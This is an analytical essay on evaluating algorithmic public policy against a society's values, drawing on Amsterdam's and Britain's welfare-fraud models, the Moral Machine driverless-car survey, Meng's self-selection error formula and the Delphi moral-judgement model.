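# Judging algorithmic policy by a society's moral values, and deciding what those values are

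## What does it mean to judge an algorithmic policy by a society's values?

Algorithmic policy-making is the use of a computed rule or model to choose or apply a public policy, such as whom an agency investigates, which patient gets treatment first or who receives a payment. The rule may be a points formula that fits on one sheet of paper or a statistical model that a computer has derived from thousands of past cases. Either way, it distributes benefits, risks and burdens, often among far more people than any official could deal with in person. Officials and their critics have therefore looked for ways to check such rules against the society's fundamental values, meaning the standards it treats as reasons for its other rules, such as equality, liberty and the protection of life. People still disagree about whether anyone can carry out such a check and who has the standing to say what the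 values are.

### Where values enter an algorithm

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that gave each welfare application a risk score. High-scoring applications went to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that obtained the code and had the city run tests on the real data, described the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Many of the decisions it describes look technical but were moral choices.

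The city's goal was to investigate fewer applicants and to reject a higher share of those it did investigate. It could as easily have used much the same mathematics to find poor residents who never claim the benefits they are entitled to, which would have been a very different policy. The officials had the model predict whether an applicant was "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. The data came from past investigations, about 3,400 of them according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), so any habit of suspecting one group too readily could pass into the model. Applicants who scored above 0.56 were to be investigated. A lower threshold would put more honest applicants through an investigation, while a higher one would let more unlawful payments through. The officials also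 had to decide how bad each of those errors was, and for whom. They chose wrongful investigation as the burden to spread evenly between groups.

Rules for allocating scarce treatment involve the same five choices (goal, categories, data, threshold, cost of each error). As a toy example of one of them, suppose a hospital ranks patients for a donated kidney by giving them one point for each year of life they would gain and *w* points for each year they have waited. Ana would gain 20 years and has just joined the list. Ben would gain 8 and has waited five years. Ana scores 20 and Ben scores 8 + 5*w*, so Ben gets the kidney whenever *w* is greater than 2.4. Doctors can estimate the 20 and the 8 from the records of earlier patients, but not *w*, because it expresses how much people care about waiting one's turn compared with total years of life.

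A driverless car may trade passengers' safety against pedestrians' without anyone having written the trade-off down as a number. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan (2017) points out that an algorithm that puts too much weight on the safety of passengers, who own the car or pay for the ride, may raise the risk to pedestrians, who had no part in the decision. Subtle design decisions can produce this imbalance, and a car that learns from experience can depart from the trade-off its programmers intended.

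| Choice | Donated kidneys | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Most years of life gained, or the sickest first | Fewest deaths on the road, or the safest ride for the customer |
| Categories | What counts as benefit: survival, years, quality of life | Which road users the software tells apart |
| Data | Records of earlier patients, some of whom had worse care than others | Recorded and simulated traffic, from some cities and not others |
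| Threshold | The score at which a patient qualifies | How likely a collision must be before the car swerves |
| Cost of each error | A kidney that fails early, against a patient who dies waiting | A needless swerve that hurts the passenger, against a late one that hurts a pedestrian |

### Society in the loop

Rahwan starts from the older engineering idea of a "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated process. This person catches mistakes, such as a credit-scoring system turning down an adult because somebody mistyped her age. They also answer for any harm the system causes, since nobody has yet found a way to punish an algorithm.

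This works well enough when everyone shares the goal. A pilot supervising an autopilot does not need to consult the passengers, because everyone wants to land safely. But many systems affect people whose interests conflict, and having an expert oversee the system does not settle whose interests should give way. So Rahwan adds a social contract, the idea from political philosophy that a government's authority rests on the agreement of the governed. In his equation, society-in-the-loop equals human-in-the-loop plus social contract.

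This scheme keeps human oversight and also requires the people affected to agree on two matters. The first is how to trade off values, such as security against privacy, or one notion of fairness against another. The second is who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens, for instance how passengers and pedestrians should share the extra safety that driverless cars could bring. Rahwan suggests that formal procedures for combining preferences could help. Another approach is to ask what rational people would accept if they did not know their own position. He cites the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to program cars with the decision that people would make without knowing whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian, which Leben takes to be the decision that makes the worst outcome least bad.

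Monitoring lets a society check whether an algorithm follows its values. Rahwan calls for "new metrics and methods to evaluate AI behavior against quantifiable human values". He wants auditors to apply them to what an algorithm does, because discrimination often emerges only when the code is combined with data, and someone reading the source code would miss it. An auditor might feed sample job applications to a hiring algorithm, or run a driving algorithm through simulated traffic. This feedback is slow, more like public reaction to a law than moment-to-moment control.

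Rahwan acknowledges several difficulties. Ethicists and lawyers are good at spotting a violated principle, but they cannot always state it in a form engineers could implement. Engineers cannot always describe their systems' behavior in a way ethicists could assess, and even "fairness" has many mathematical definitions. Harms to third parties are hard to quantify when the causal chain is long. A system may also behave well only while someone is examining it, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests, so he wants audits to continue under real conditions.

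Rahwan sees much merit in the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that lay people cannot know enough about every policy to direct it. But he replies that the public still shapes moral norms, and that experts alone cannot dictate them. (He helped build the Moral Machine, an online survey that collects people's choices in driverless-car dilemmas.) His reply seems right, but it leaves open how to tell a considered norm from the uninformed opinion that worried Lippmann.

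### Four parts of an evaluation

Take the loop apart and an evaluation turns out to need four things:

1. a statement of the values that the policy should respect;
2. a way to measure them, so that people can tell more of a value from less;
3. a test of the policy on those measures;
4. an authority that settles disputes, including disputes about the first three.

Rahwan covers the first three parts fairly thoroughly. For the fourth, he offers methods of negotiation and calls for regulation and oversight, but he doesn't say who decides when negotiation fails. Models used to detect benefit fraud are an example of why each part matters.

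Without a statement of what a society values, the same figures can support opposite verdicts on a policy. Amsterdam's first model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. These figures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but when the model flagged a Dutch applicant it was wrong 40% of the time, against 33% for a non-Dutch applicant, so by that measure it treated the Dutch worse. Which of these differences is unfair depends on what a society means by equal treatment, and the city had to state what it meant. It chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for the non-Dutch and 13.7% for the Dutch.

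Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used a different standard for its model that looks for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department counted an outcome as "good" when a group's rate of referral to staff was consistent with the rate at which staff then confirmed fraud. By that standard the model did well on claimants aged 16 to 24. It referred their requests 1.67 times as often as those of 35-to-44-year-olds, and the referrals proved correct 1.21 times as often. By Amsterdam's standard the same result could well count as unfair, because the two ratios imply that younger claimants also had more mistaken referrals per request, unless staff upheld roughly two thirds or more of the referrals in the older group.

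A value is of little use in judging a policy if nobody can measure whether the policy meets it. British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP could test its model on only one, age, because too few of the claimants it referred had answered the optional questions about the others. It also compared people who reported an illness with people who did not, but warned that this was not a substitute for data on disability. The department is also unsure how much fraud there is to catch. Sir Peter Schofield, then its most senior official, told Parliament in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that it runs no programme of random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent advances. He added that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. These gaps in the data make it hard for an outsider to assess the department's claim that the model is "reasonable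 and proportionate".

Some agencies never test their models for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Tests on trial data can also miss bias that appears in live use. Amsterdam found that its first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as people of Western nationality. Its data scientists changed the weight given to different past cases in training, and the gap nearly vanished on the trial data. But when the city used the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the nationality bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and it led to more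 investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. The city announced in November that it would shelve the project. If it had stopped testing after the correction, it would have wrongly concluded that the model was fair. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch algorithm register, still includes the earlier finding that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

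Amsterdam had stated a value, measured it and tested for it, but this could not resolve a dispute over whether to use the model at all. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought the model disproportionate. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city had removed some variables in response to the council's earlier comments, but it overruled the main objection and went ahead. The city therefore both built the model and judged the complaint against it. Better results for wrongly flagged applicants could not have met the council's objection, because it opposed the scoring itself.

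The British case has a similar weakness. DWP chose the standard, ran the test and judged the result to be of "minimal" concern, although its model had referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals with no better accuracy. It did promise to retrain the model. Claimants can appeal against a refused payment, but the department's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists no separate process for challenging the model. The IMA, an outside watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination and closed the matter in August 2026. It reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it had seen evidence, some of it classified, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But a model that doesn't use nationality can still be biased, because other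 facts about a person can correlate with it. Amsterdam also kept nationality out of its model, and the first version was biased against foreigners.

### Why approval is not enough

Suppose a city has all four parts, and a poll finds that 70% of residents approve of its model. The poll supports a descriptive claim about what people think is right, whereas "the city ought to use the model" is a normative claim about what is right. Inferring the second claim from the first requires a further premise, roughly that whatever most residents approve of is right, which is itself normative. A second poll on whether majorities are always right would not establish that premise, because it would only show what people think.

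There are good reasons not to judge a policy by a society's values. Majorities have supported laws that kept women from voting and laws that made homosexuality a crime. If support made those laws right, the people who campaigned against them were mistaken until majority opinion changed, which is hard to believe. The people who approve of a policy are also often not the people it burdens. About 35,000 Amsterdammers were on welfare at the end of 2024, and the rest of the city could outvote them without risking an investigation. Rahwan also notes that smartphones have changed what people accept about privacy. If current approval were the test, a policy that people first objected to could pass once they got used to it.

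Approval is still evidence of what a society's values are. In a democracy, it also contributes to legitimacy, a decision-maker's standing to make rules that bind people who disagree, although a legitimate policy can be wrong.

It also matters whether a poll records moral preferences, moral judgements or fundamental values. A moral preference is a choice between outcomes in a dilemma, such as saving the passenger or the pedestrian. A moral judgement is a verdict that an act or outcome is right, wrong, better or worse. A fundamental value is a standard that underlies many such verdicts. One person's answers can conflict. She may choose the child over the old man when a survey forces her to pick, but judge that carmakers would do wrong to program age into a car, and explain that judgement by her belief in equality. If a carmaker relied only on her forced choice, it would build a car she objects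 to.

Value pluralism is often confused with moral relativism. Pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to the others. Relativism is the view that moral claims are true or justified only relative to a society or framework. A pluralist can believe that equality and the protection of life bind everyone everywhere. She denies only that one is a form of the other, so she expects hard choices like the size of *w*. A relativist need not be a pluralist, since a society's framework might contain a single basic value.

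Relativism ties moral truth to the society, but majority approval makes a policy right only if the society's framework is whatever its majority favours at the time. A society that treats equality as a reason for its other rules can condemn its own popular policies by that standard. Even if Amsterdam's residents had voted overwhelmingly for a model that wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often, the city would still have failed by the value it had set for itself.

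## How are moral judgements collected from millions of people?

Rahwan proposes checking algorithms against people's values, which requires first finding out what those values are. One of the largest attempts is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Rahwan helped to build. Visitors see a driverless car whose brakes have failed and choose who should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. Each decision is a moral preference. It may also show what the person judges to be right, but that is harder to establish and depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the question.

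### A session of 13 dilemmas

In each dilemma, the car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. The visitor chooses what the car should do by clicking on one of two pictures. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that includes a homeless person, a pregnant woman, a criminal and a dog. A button brings up a written description for visitors who can't identify the characters from the pictures.

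The dilemmas vary nine factors. Each session includes two dilemmas for each of six factors: species (humans or pets), number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random. The software randomises the other three factors throughout: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because jaywalking is assigned at random, the young jaywalk about as often as the old, so it can't explain why users spare one age group more than the other. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

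At the end of a session, the site showed visitors how their choices compared with everyone else's and let them share the result on social media. It also offered an optional survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, which 492,921 people completed. Participants found the site through press coverage and word of mouth, not through recruitment.

### The average marginal component effect

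With nine factors changing at once, a single choice reveals little. Someone who saves a girl crossing legally over an old man who is jaywalking may care about age, sex or the law. Awad and colleagues therefore estimated an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each factor. It is the difference between how often users spared characters of one kind and how often they spared characters of the opposite kind, averaged over all the combinations of the other factors. For age:

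AMCE = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

A value of 0 would mean that age made no difference on average, and a value of 1 that users always spared the young. The result was 0.49. In a dilemma between young and old, exactly one group survives, so their survival probabilities add up to 1. If *p* is the probability that the young survive, then *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, and *p* = 0.745. Users spared the young in about 74.5% of these choices and the old in about 25.5%.

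This is a share of choices, not a share of people. Everyone might favour the young three times out of four, or 49% of people might save the young every time while the other 51% ignore age and so save the young half the time (0.49 + 0.51/2 = 0.745). It would be much easier to agree on a rule in the first case than in the second, but the AMCE is the same in both.

The effect of one factor also depends on what it competes with. A user who slightly prefers to save women but cares a lot about the law will save the women when both groups are crossing legally, but will save whoever has the green light when only one group does. Her choices will produce a small effect for sex, even if she always saves women when the groups differ only in sex. Awad and colleagues wanted this because they were trying to find out how much each factor matters relative to the others.

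### What people chose

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old (which conflicts with Germany's ethics rules for driverless cars). The next strongest were for sparing people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, and women. The two weakest were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

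Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Users were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, but more likely to spare a criminal than a cat.

None of the six user characteristics that the survey asked about reversed a preference. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example, but women did so more strongly. Awad and colleagues report that men were 0.06% less inclined to spare women, and that people who were one standard deviation more religious were 0.09% more inclined to spare humans over pets. These units are probably wrong. The underlying regression records whether a user spared the women in a given dilemma, so coefficients of 0.06 and 0.09 should mean differences of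 six and nine percentage points, which are still modest.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine AMCEs, rescaled so that every factor counted equally. Then they used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger least increases the variation within groups. This produced three large clusters.

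The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its users had a much weaker preference than the others for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. Its users had the strongest preference for sparing the young and people of high status, and also strongly preferred sparing women and the fit. They were less inclined than the others to put humans before pets. The preferences for sparing pedestrians and for sparing people who cross legally were each about the same across all three clusters.

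Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) later pointed out in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that most countries agree on the direction of the preferences and differ mainly in how strong those preferences are. Language doesn't seem to explain the clusters, because they reappeared when the team looked only at people who had relied on the pictures.

National preferences also correlated with other characteristics of the countries. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, as measured with World Values Survey data, the more its users' choices differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries). Users in countries with greater income inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data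 are reliable. The patterns are decent evidence that the site measured something real, since pure noise wouldn't correlate with inequality or the rule of law. But they can't show how much of the variation comes from national morality and how much from who visited the site. If only a wealthy minority in a poor country had the time and internet access to play, the site may have compared that minority with a much broader group of Americans.

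### What a click leaves out

In the Moral Machine, the characters' identities and fates are certain. A real car would have to act on probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the shape ahead is a child and a 20% chance of hitting it. Awad and colleagues illustrate how this changes the problem with a hypothetical example in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One driverless program would cut this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs kill 20 people, but they distribute the deaths very differently. The deaths come from billions of small decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when overtaking, rather than from a single dramatic choice. Awad and colleagues accept that their data don't settle which program is better, and offer the data as a starting point for studying the question.

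The site doesn't record reasons. One user might save a girl because she has more years ahead of her, and another because a child can't be blamed for stepping into the road. They click on the same picture, but they may well disagree about whether to save a 25-year-old over a 60-year-old. A policymaker who knows only the clicks can't tell which principle to extend to new cases.

The site also did not ask about ethnicity. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, expect that many people would have favoured their own ethnic or religious group, since smaller studies have found such preferences. They argue that policymakers should ignore these preferences, however strong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a society's values from the data, because the designers had already influenced which prejudices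 could appear in the results by including sex, fitness and social status and leaving out ethnicity.

Answers also depend on whether the question is about cars in general or one's own car. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey by members of the Moral Machine team, in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. But participants also said they would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. In the Moral Machine, participants judge only what the car should do, and they are never inside it.

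Finally, users had only two options. They couldn't tell the car to slow down and stop, or to ignore a factor altogether. Awad and colleagues restricted the options deliberately so that people would face a hard choice with no fully satisfying answer. They say this restriction is also why the responses alone are not enough to decide how to program a car.

### Adding the option of equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that someone who has to choose between killing men and killing women can't say that sex shouldn't matter. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, sex and ethnicity. They asked one direct question about each factor instead of showing pictures that varied in several ways at once. About half of the participants had to choose which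 group to save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did.

The 87.7% figure also needs care, because Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only sex. People who would use sex only to break a tie still had to answer "women". This probably explains why the figure implies a gap of about 75 points between women and men, which is larger than the Moral Machine's 49-point gap for age, even though sex was one of the weaker factors in the Moral Machine.

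In *Reply to*, their response to this criticism, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agreed that the method can affect the answers but thought that the wording had favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that an option to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy but that fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray had already tested a wording between these two. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it, and Awad and colleagues calculated that support for equality had fallen by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions.

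They also released their own data. After the 13 dilemmas, some users had seen a page with a slider for each factor. They could move the age slider, for example, towards the young, towards the old or to the middle. The responses from 585,531 people showed the same four preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. The middle was the most common position for sex, fitness, pedestrians and inaction. It was also the most common for social status, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

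The slider answers may have been influenced by the test itself, since users had just made 13 forced choices and each slider started roughly where those choices had put it. But the results were similar among people who had moved the slider in question, so the two-option format probably doesn't fully explain the preference for the young. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who wanted cars to ignore a factor could have ignored it when choosing, which would have brought its effect close to zero. The status result counts against this argument, because many users evidently wanted people treated equally regardless of status and still didn't choose that way.

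Equal treatment can also mean several things. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, an instruction to treat them equally doesn't specify where to steer. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore replaced the vague third option with three specific rules that ignore personal characteristics: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Their 102 participants preferred one of these impartial rules 68% of the time. They preferred staying on course 76% of the time, random choice 67% and alternating 61%.

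Paulo and colleagues also compared their age result with those of Bigman and Gray's two studies:

| Third option | Chose it for sex | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

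The samples differ, and the last is small, so wording may not explain the whole drop. A city that asked its residents whether driverless cars should ignore a person's sex would still get much the same answer from any of these questions. If it asked about age, it could get a majority for either side by changing the third option, so it would be wrong to say that people simply want equality or simply want to save the young.

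### Why size does not cure self-selection

Even with better questions, it matters who answers them. Most Moral Machine users who completed the survey had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties, and only 27% of those who gave demographic information were women. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. Savulescu and colleagues share this concern but say that "the massive size of the dataset helps to alleviate" it. They point out that many thousands of women, older people and others also took part, so Awad and colleagues could compare groups, and that the differences were tiny. They conclude that the nine preferences are probably global.

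The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has worked out exactly how size and self-selection interact. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proves that when *n* people out of a population of *N* answer a question, the gap between their average answer and the whole population's average is

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much people disagree. The symbol ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and giving a particular answer. If people who would save the young are more likely to visit the site, ρ is positive and the survey overstates support for saving the young.

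To prove the identity, let *R* be 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else, let *G* be each person's answer, and let *f* = *n*/*N* be the fraction who take part. The average answer in the sample equals the population average of *R* × *G*, divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, which here are σ for *G* and √(*f*(1 − *f*)) for *R*. Dividing the second by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which equals √((*N* − *n*)/*n*). The identity holds however people came to take part, but it assumes that their recorded answers are accurate, so it does not account for the problems with forced choices.

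Suppose 500,000 of a country's 250 million adults answer a yes-or-no question. (The largest national group in the Moral Machine had 448,125 respondents.) If the country is evenly split, σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.005, the error can be calculated as follows: (*N* − *n*)/*n* is 499, its square root is about 22.3, and the error is 0.005 × 22.3 × 0.5, or about 5.6 percentage points. The survey result would be 55.6% in favour when the true figure is 50%.

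Even a correlation of 0.005 can matter. In this example, it means that about 22 in every 10,000 people on the "yes" side take part, compared with 18 in every 10,000 on the "no" side. Such a difference would be hard to notice, and a website about cars that kill people could easily produce it.

The typical error in a simple random sample of *m* people is 0.5/√*m*, which reaches 5.6 points when *m* is about 80. The half-million volunteers therefore give an estimate about as accurate as one from roughly 80 people picked at random. Random selection works so well because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√*N*, or about 0.00006 in this country. A researcher who treated the volunteers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.14 points, some 40 times smaller than the actual error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". More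 volunteers may not help. If another 500,000 arrived in the same proportions of 22 to 18, the result would still be 55.6%, with an even smaller reported margin of error.

Meng's own example is the 2016 American presidential election. Using a large pre-election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. He could estimate ρ because the election result was known. It can't be estimated from a sample alone, since everyone in the sample took part, and there is no equivalent of an election result for views on whom driverless cars should kill. The 0.005 in the calculation above is therefore an illustration, and the real figure for the Moral Machine could be larger or smaller.

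Savulescu and colleagues are wrong if they mean that size makes the sample more representative, but their point about comparing groups has some merit. A large sample contains enough women for researchers to give their answers more weight. Savulescu and colleagues repeat the figure of 0.06% for the difference between men and women, which is probably a hundred times too small. But even with a six-point difference, raising women's share from 27% to 50% would increase the proportion of choices that save women by only about 1.4 points. Awad and colleagues tried a fuller correction by reweighting American users to match census data on sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians, which was the second weakest effect.

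Reweighting can correct only for measured characteristics. It assumes that the women who visited the site answered as other women of the same age, income and education would have. But the visitors may differ from those other women in their interest in technology or their willingness to play a game about death, which censuses don't record.

How much this matters depends on the size of the preference. An error of 5.6 points in the share of choices changes an AMCE by about 11 points, because each point one side gains is lost by the other. That could create or hide the weakest preferences on the list, but the preference for the young is much harder to explain away. If each person made one choice, people who favour the young would have to be almost three times as likely to take part as people who favour the old for an evenly divided public to produce a 74.5% share for the young.

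## Does predicting moral judgements amount to understanding morality?

The Moral Machine shows what people chose in its own dilemmas, but policymakers often need a judgement on a case that no survey covered. Researchers have therefore trained programs on large collections of moral judgements to predict how people would judge new cases. If the predictions are accurate, a city could check a draft policy against public opinion without running another survey. Accurate predictions would not by themselves show that a program understands right and wrong, or that its verdicts should carry weight of their own.

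### Delphi

The most prominent of these programs is Delphi, which a team of mostly American researchers released in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. A user types in a situation and gets a verdict of a few words. The verdict is "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child".

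Delphi is a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from text. Its developers started with a version of a general Google model that had 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from existing datasets and were made mainly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States (people who do small online tasks for pay). The developers produced some items mechanically, for example by changing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and supplying the answer "no, it is kind".

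Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8% of items it had not seen in training. The general language models that the team tested without examples scored between 60.2% (GPT-3) and 79.5% (GPT-4). Those models are now several generations old, and the comparison favoured Delphi even then because it had trained on a huge number of items from the same sources. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when the team added some worked examples to its instructions, so part of the gap came from Delphi's exposure to the way items in this dataset are labelled.

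The check behind the 92.8% also seems fairly lenient. Three crowdworkers looked at each of 1,000 answers, and the majority decided whether it was plausible. A plausible answer isn't always the one most people would have given. Much of the test was easy, since Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data (fewer than 2,000 judgements).

A smaller test is more impressive, because a program that had only learned that "killing" is a bad word could not have produced the same results. The team wrote 259 situations that add details to a simple act, such as ignoring a phone call during working hours, or ignoring one from a friend after a fight. Whenever the added details made people's verdicts harsher or milder, Delphi's verdicts moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases they also matched the size of the change.

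### One side of reflective equilibrium

Jiang and colleagues also looked for bias. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights, so they counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error. Delphi got 1.3% of the statements wrong overall, but about 6% of those that described people by social and economic position. Within that category, error rates were highest for poor and homeless people. There were no errors for descriptions of gender and sexual orientation.

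When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall error rate fell to 0.2%. They think Delphi had picked up people's ideals as well as the facts of an unequal world. This is plausible, since someone could read "homeless people have the right to own property" as a claim about how the world treats them. But the right answer to every statement was yes, so a program that agreed with everything would have got a perfect score. The result proves that Delphi has some biases but doesn't show that they are small.

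Delphi's design follows a 1951 proposal by the American philosopher John Rawls to look for moral principles in the pattern of many people's judgements about cases. Rawls later concluded that such judgements can contain prejudices shared by a whole society, so a theory of justice must be able to correct those judgements. This led him to reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi does only part of this process. It generalises from judgements but has no principle it could use to reject one.

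The team tried two ways of supplying what was missing. First, they collected about 78,000 questions the public had typed into Delphi's online demonstration, many of them about race, gender or religion, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. Retraining on the corrections cut the human-rights errors from 1.3% to 0.7%. The corrections were still only more judgements, though the team had picked them to fill gaps.

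The second attempt added ten principles, such as "do not kill", which the team wrote into software that also collects Delphi's verdicts on a situation, its parts and paraphrases of it. The software marks verdicts that contradict each other and chooses the overall verdict that best fits the rest. In "mass genocide for greater good", achieving a greater good counts as positive, but genocide is negative and breaks the rule against killing, so the overall verdict is negative. This version did 3.7% better on questions that users had designed to trip Delphi up and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. Users can also trace a verdict back to the rules behind it. However, the ten rules stay fixed however often they clash with people's judgements, whereas in reflective equilibrium people can revise their principles as well as their judgements.

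### An argument for "yes"

Someone who thinks that an accurate predictor understands morality could argue like this:

1. Anyone who gives correct moral verdicts on new cases understands morality.
2. The model gives correct moral verdicts on new cases.
3. So the model understands morality.

This is roughly how people judge each other's understanding. A teacher can't look inside a pupil's head, so she sets problems the pupil hasn't seen and marks the answers. It would be unfair to refuse a machine the same treatment merely because it is a machine.

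The second premise uses the word "correct", but Delphi's score measures agreement with crowdworkers. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) say that treating such agreement as moral correctness is a category error. They compare it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had a weight that a scale could confirm, but there is no such check for a moral verdict, and the average opinion may be a prejudice. Talat and colleagues note that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. A model that learned from those people would get a high score by repeating those views.

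This is a good objection to premise 2, for the same reason that a poll in favour of a policy can't show that the policy is right. But Jiang and colleagues claim only that Delphi describes what certain Americans think, and the objection doesn't count against that. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that gives moral verdicts can't be purely descriptive, because calling something wrong tells people how to act. That seems too general. "Most of the people we asked would call this wrong" is a description, even when a program produces it. But Delphi gives its verdicts without saying whose views they describe, which makes them easy to take as advice.

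Delphi's training data also mix moral judgements with other kinds. It correctly rates drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as "bad", but most people would call that unwise rather than immoral. Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychologists who see no clear line between morality and social convention. This may justify including judgements about manners, but not judgements about allergies, which have nothing to do with convention. A program can score well without distinguishing moral judgements from other kinds, because the labels don't distinguish them either. A government has to distinguish them, because it may punish theft but has little justification for punishing people who drink something they are allergic to.

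The test items also came from the same sources as the training items, so Delphi's score does little to show how it handles unfamiliar cases. Talat and colleagues note that much of the text came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Questions about how to treat a flatmate are quite different from questions about who should get a kidney. On stranger questions, Delphi makes mistakes that people rarely make, and Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The evidence therefore supports only a weaker version of premise 2, that Delphi usually gives verdicts its crowdworkers would accept on cases similar to the ones it trained on.

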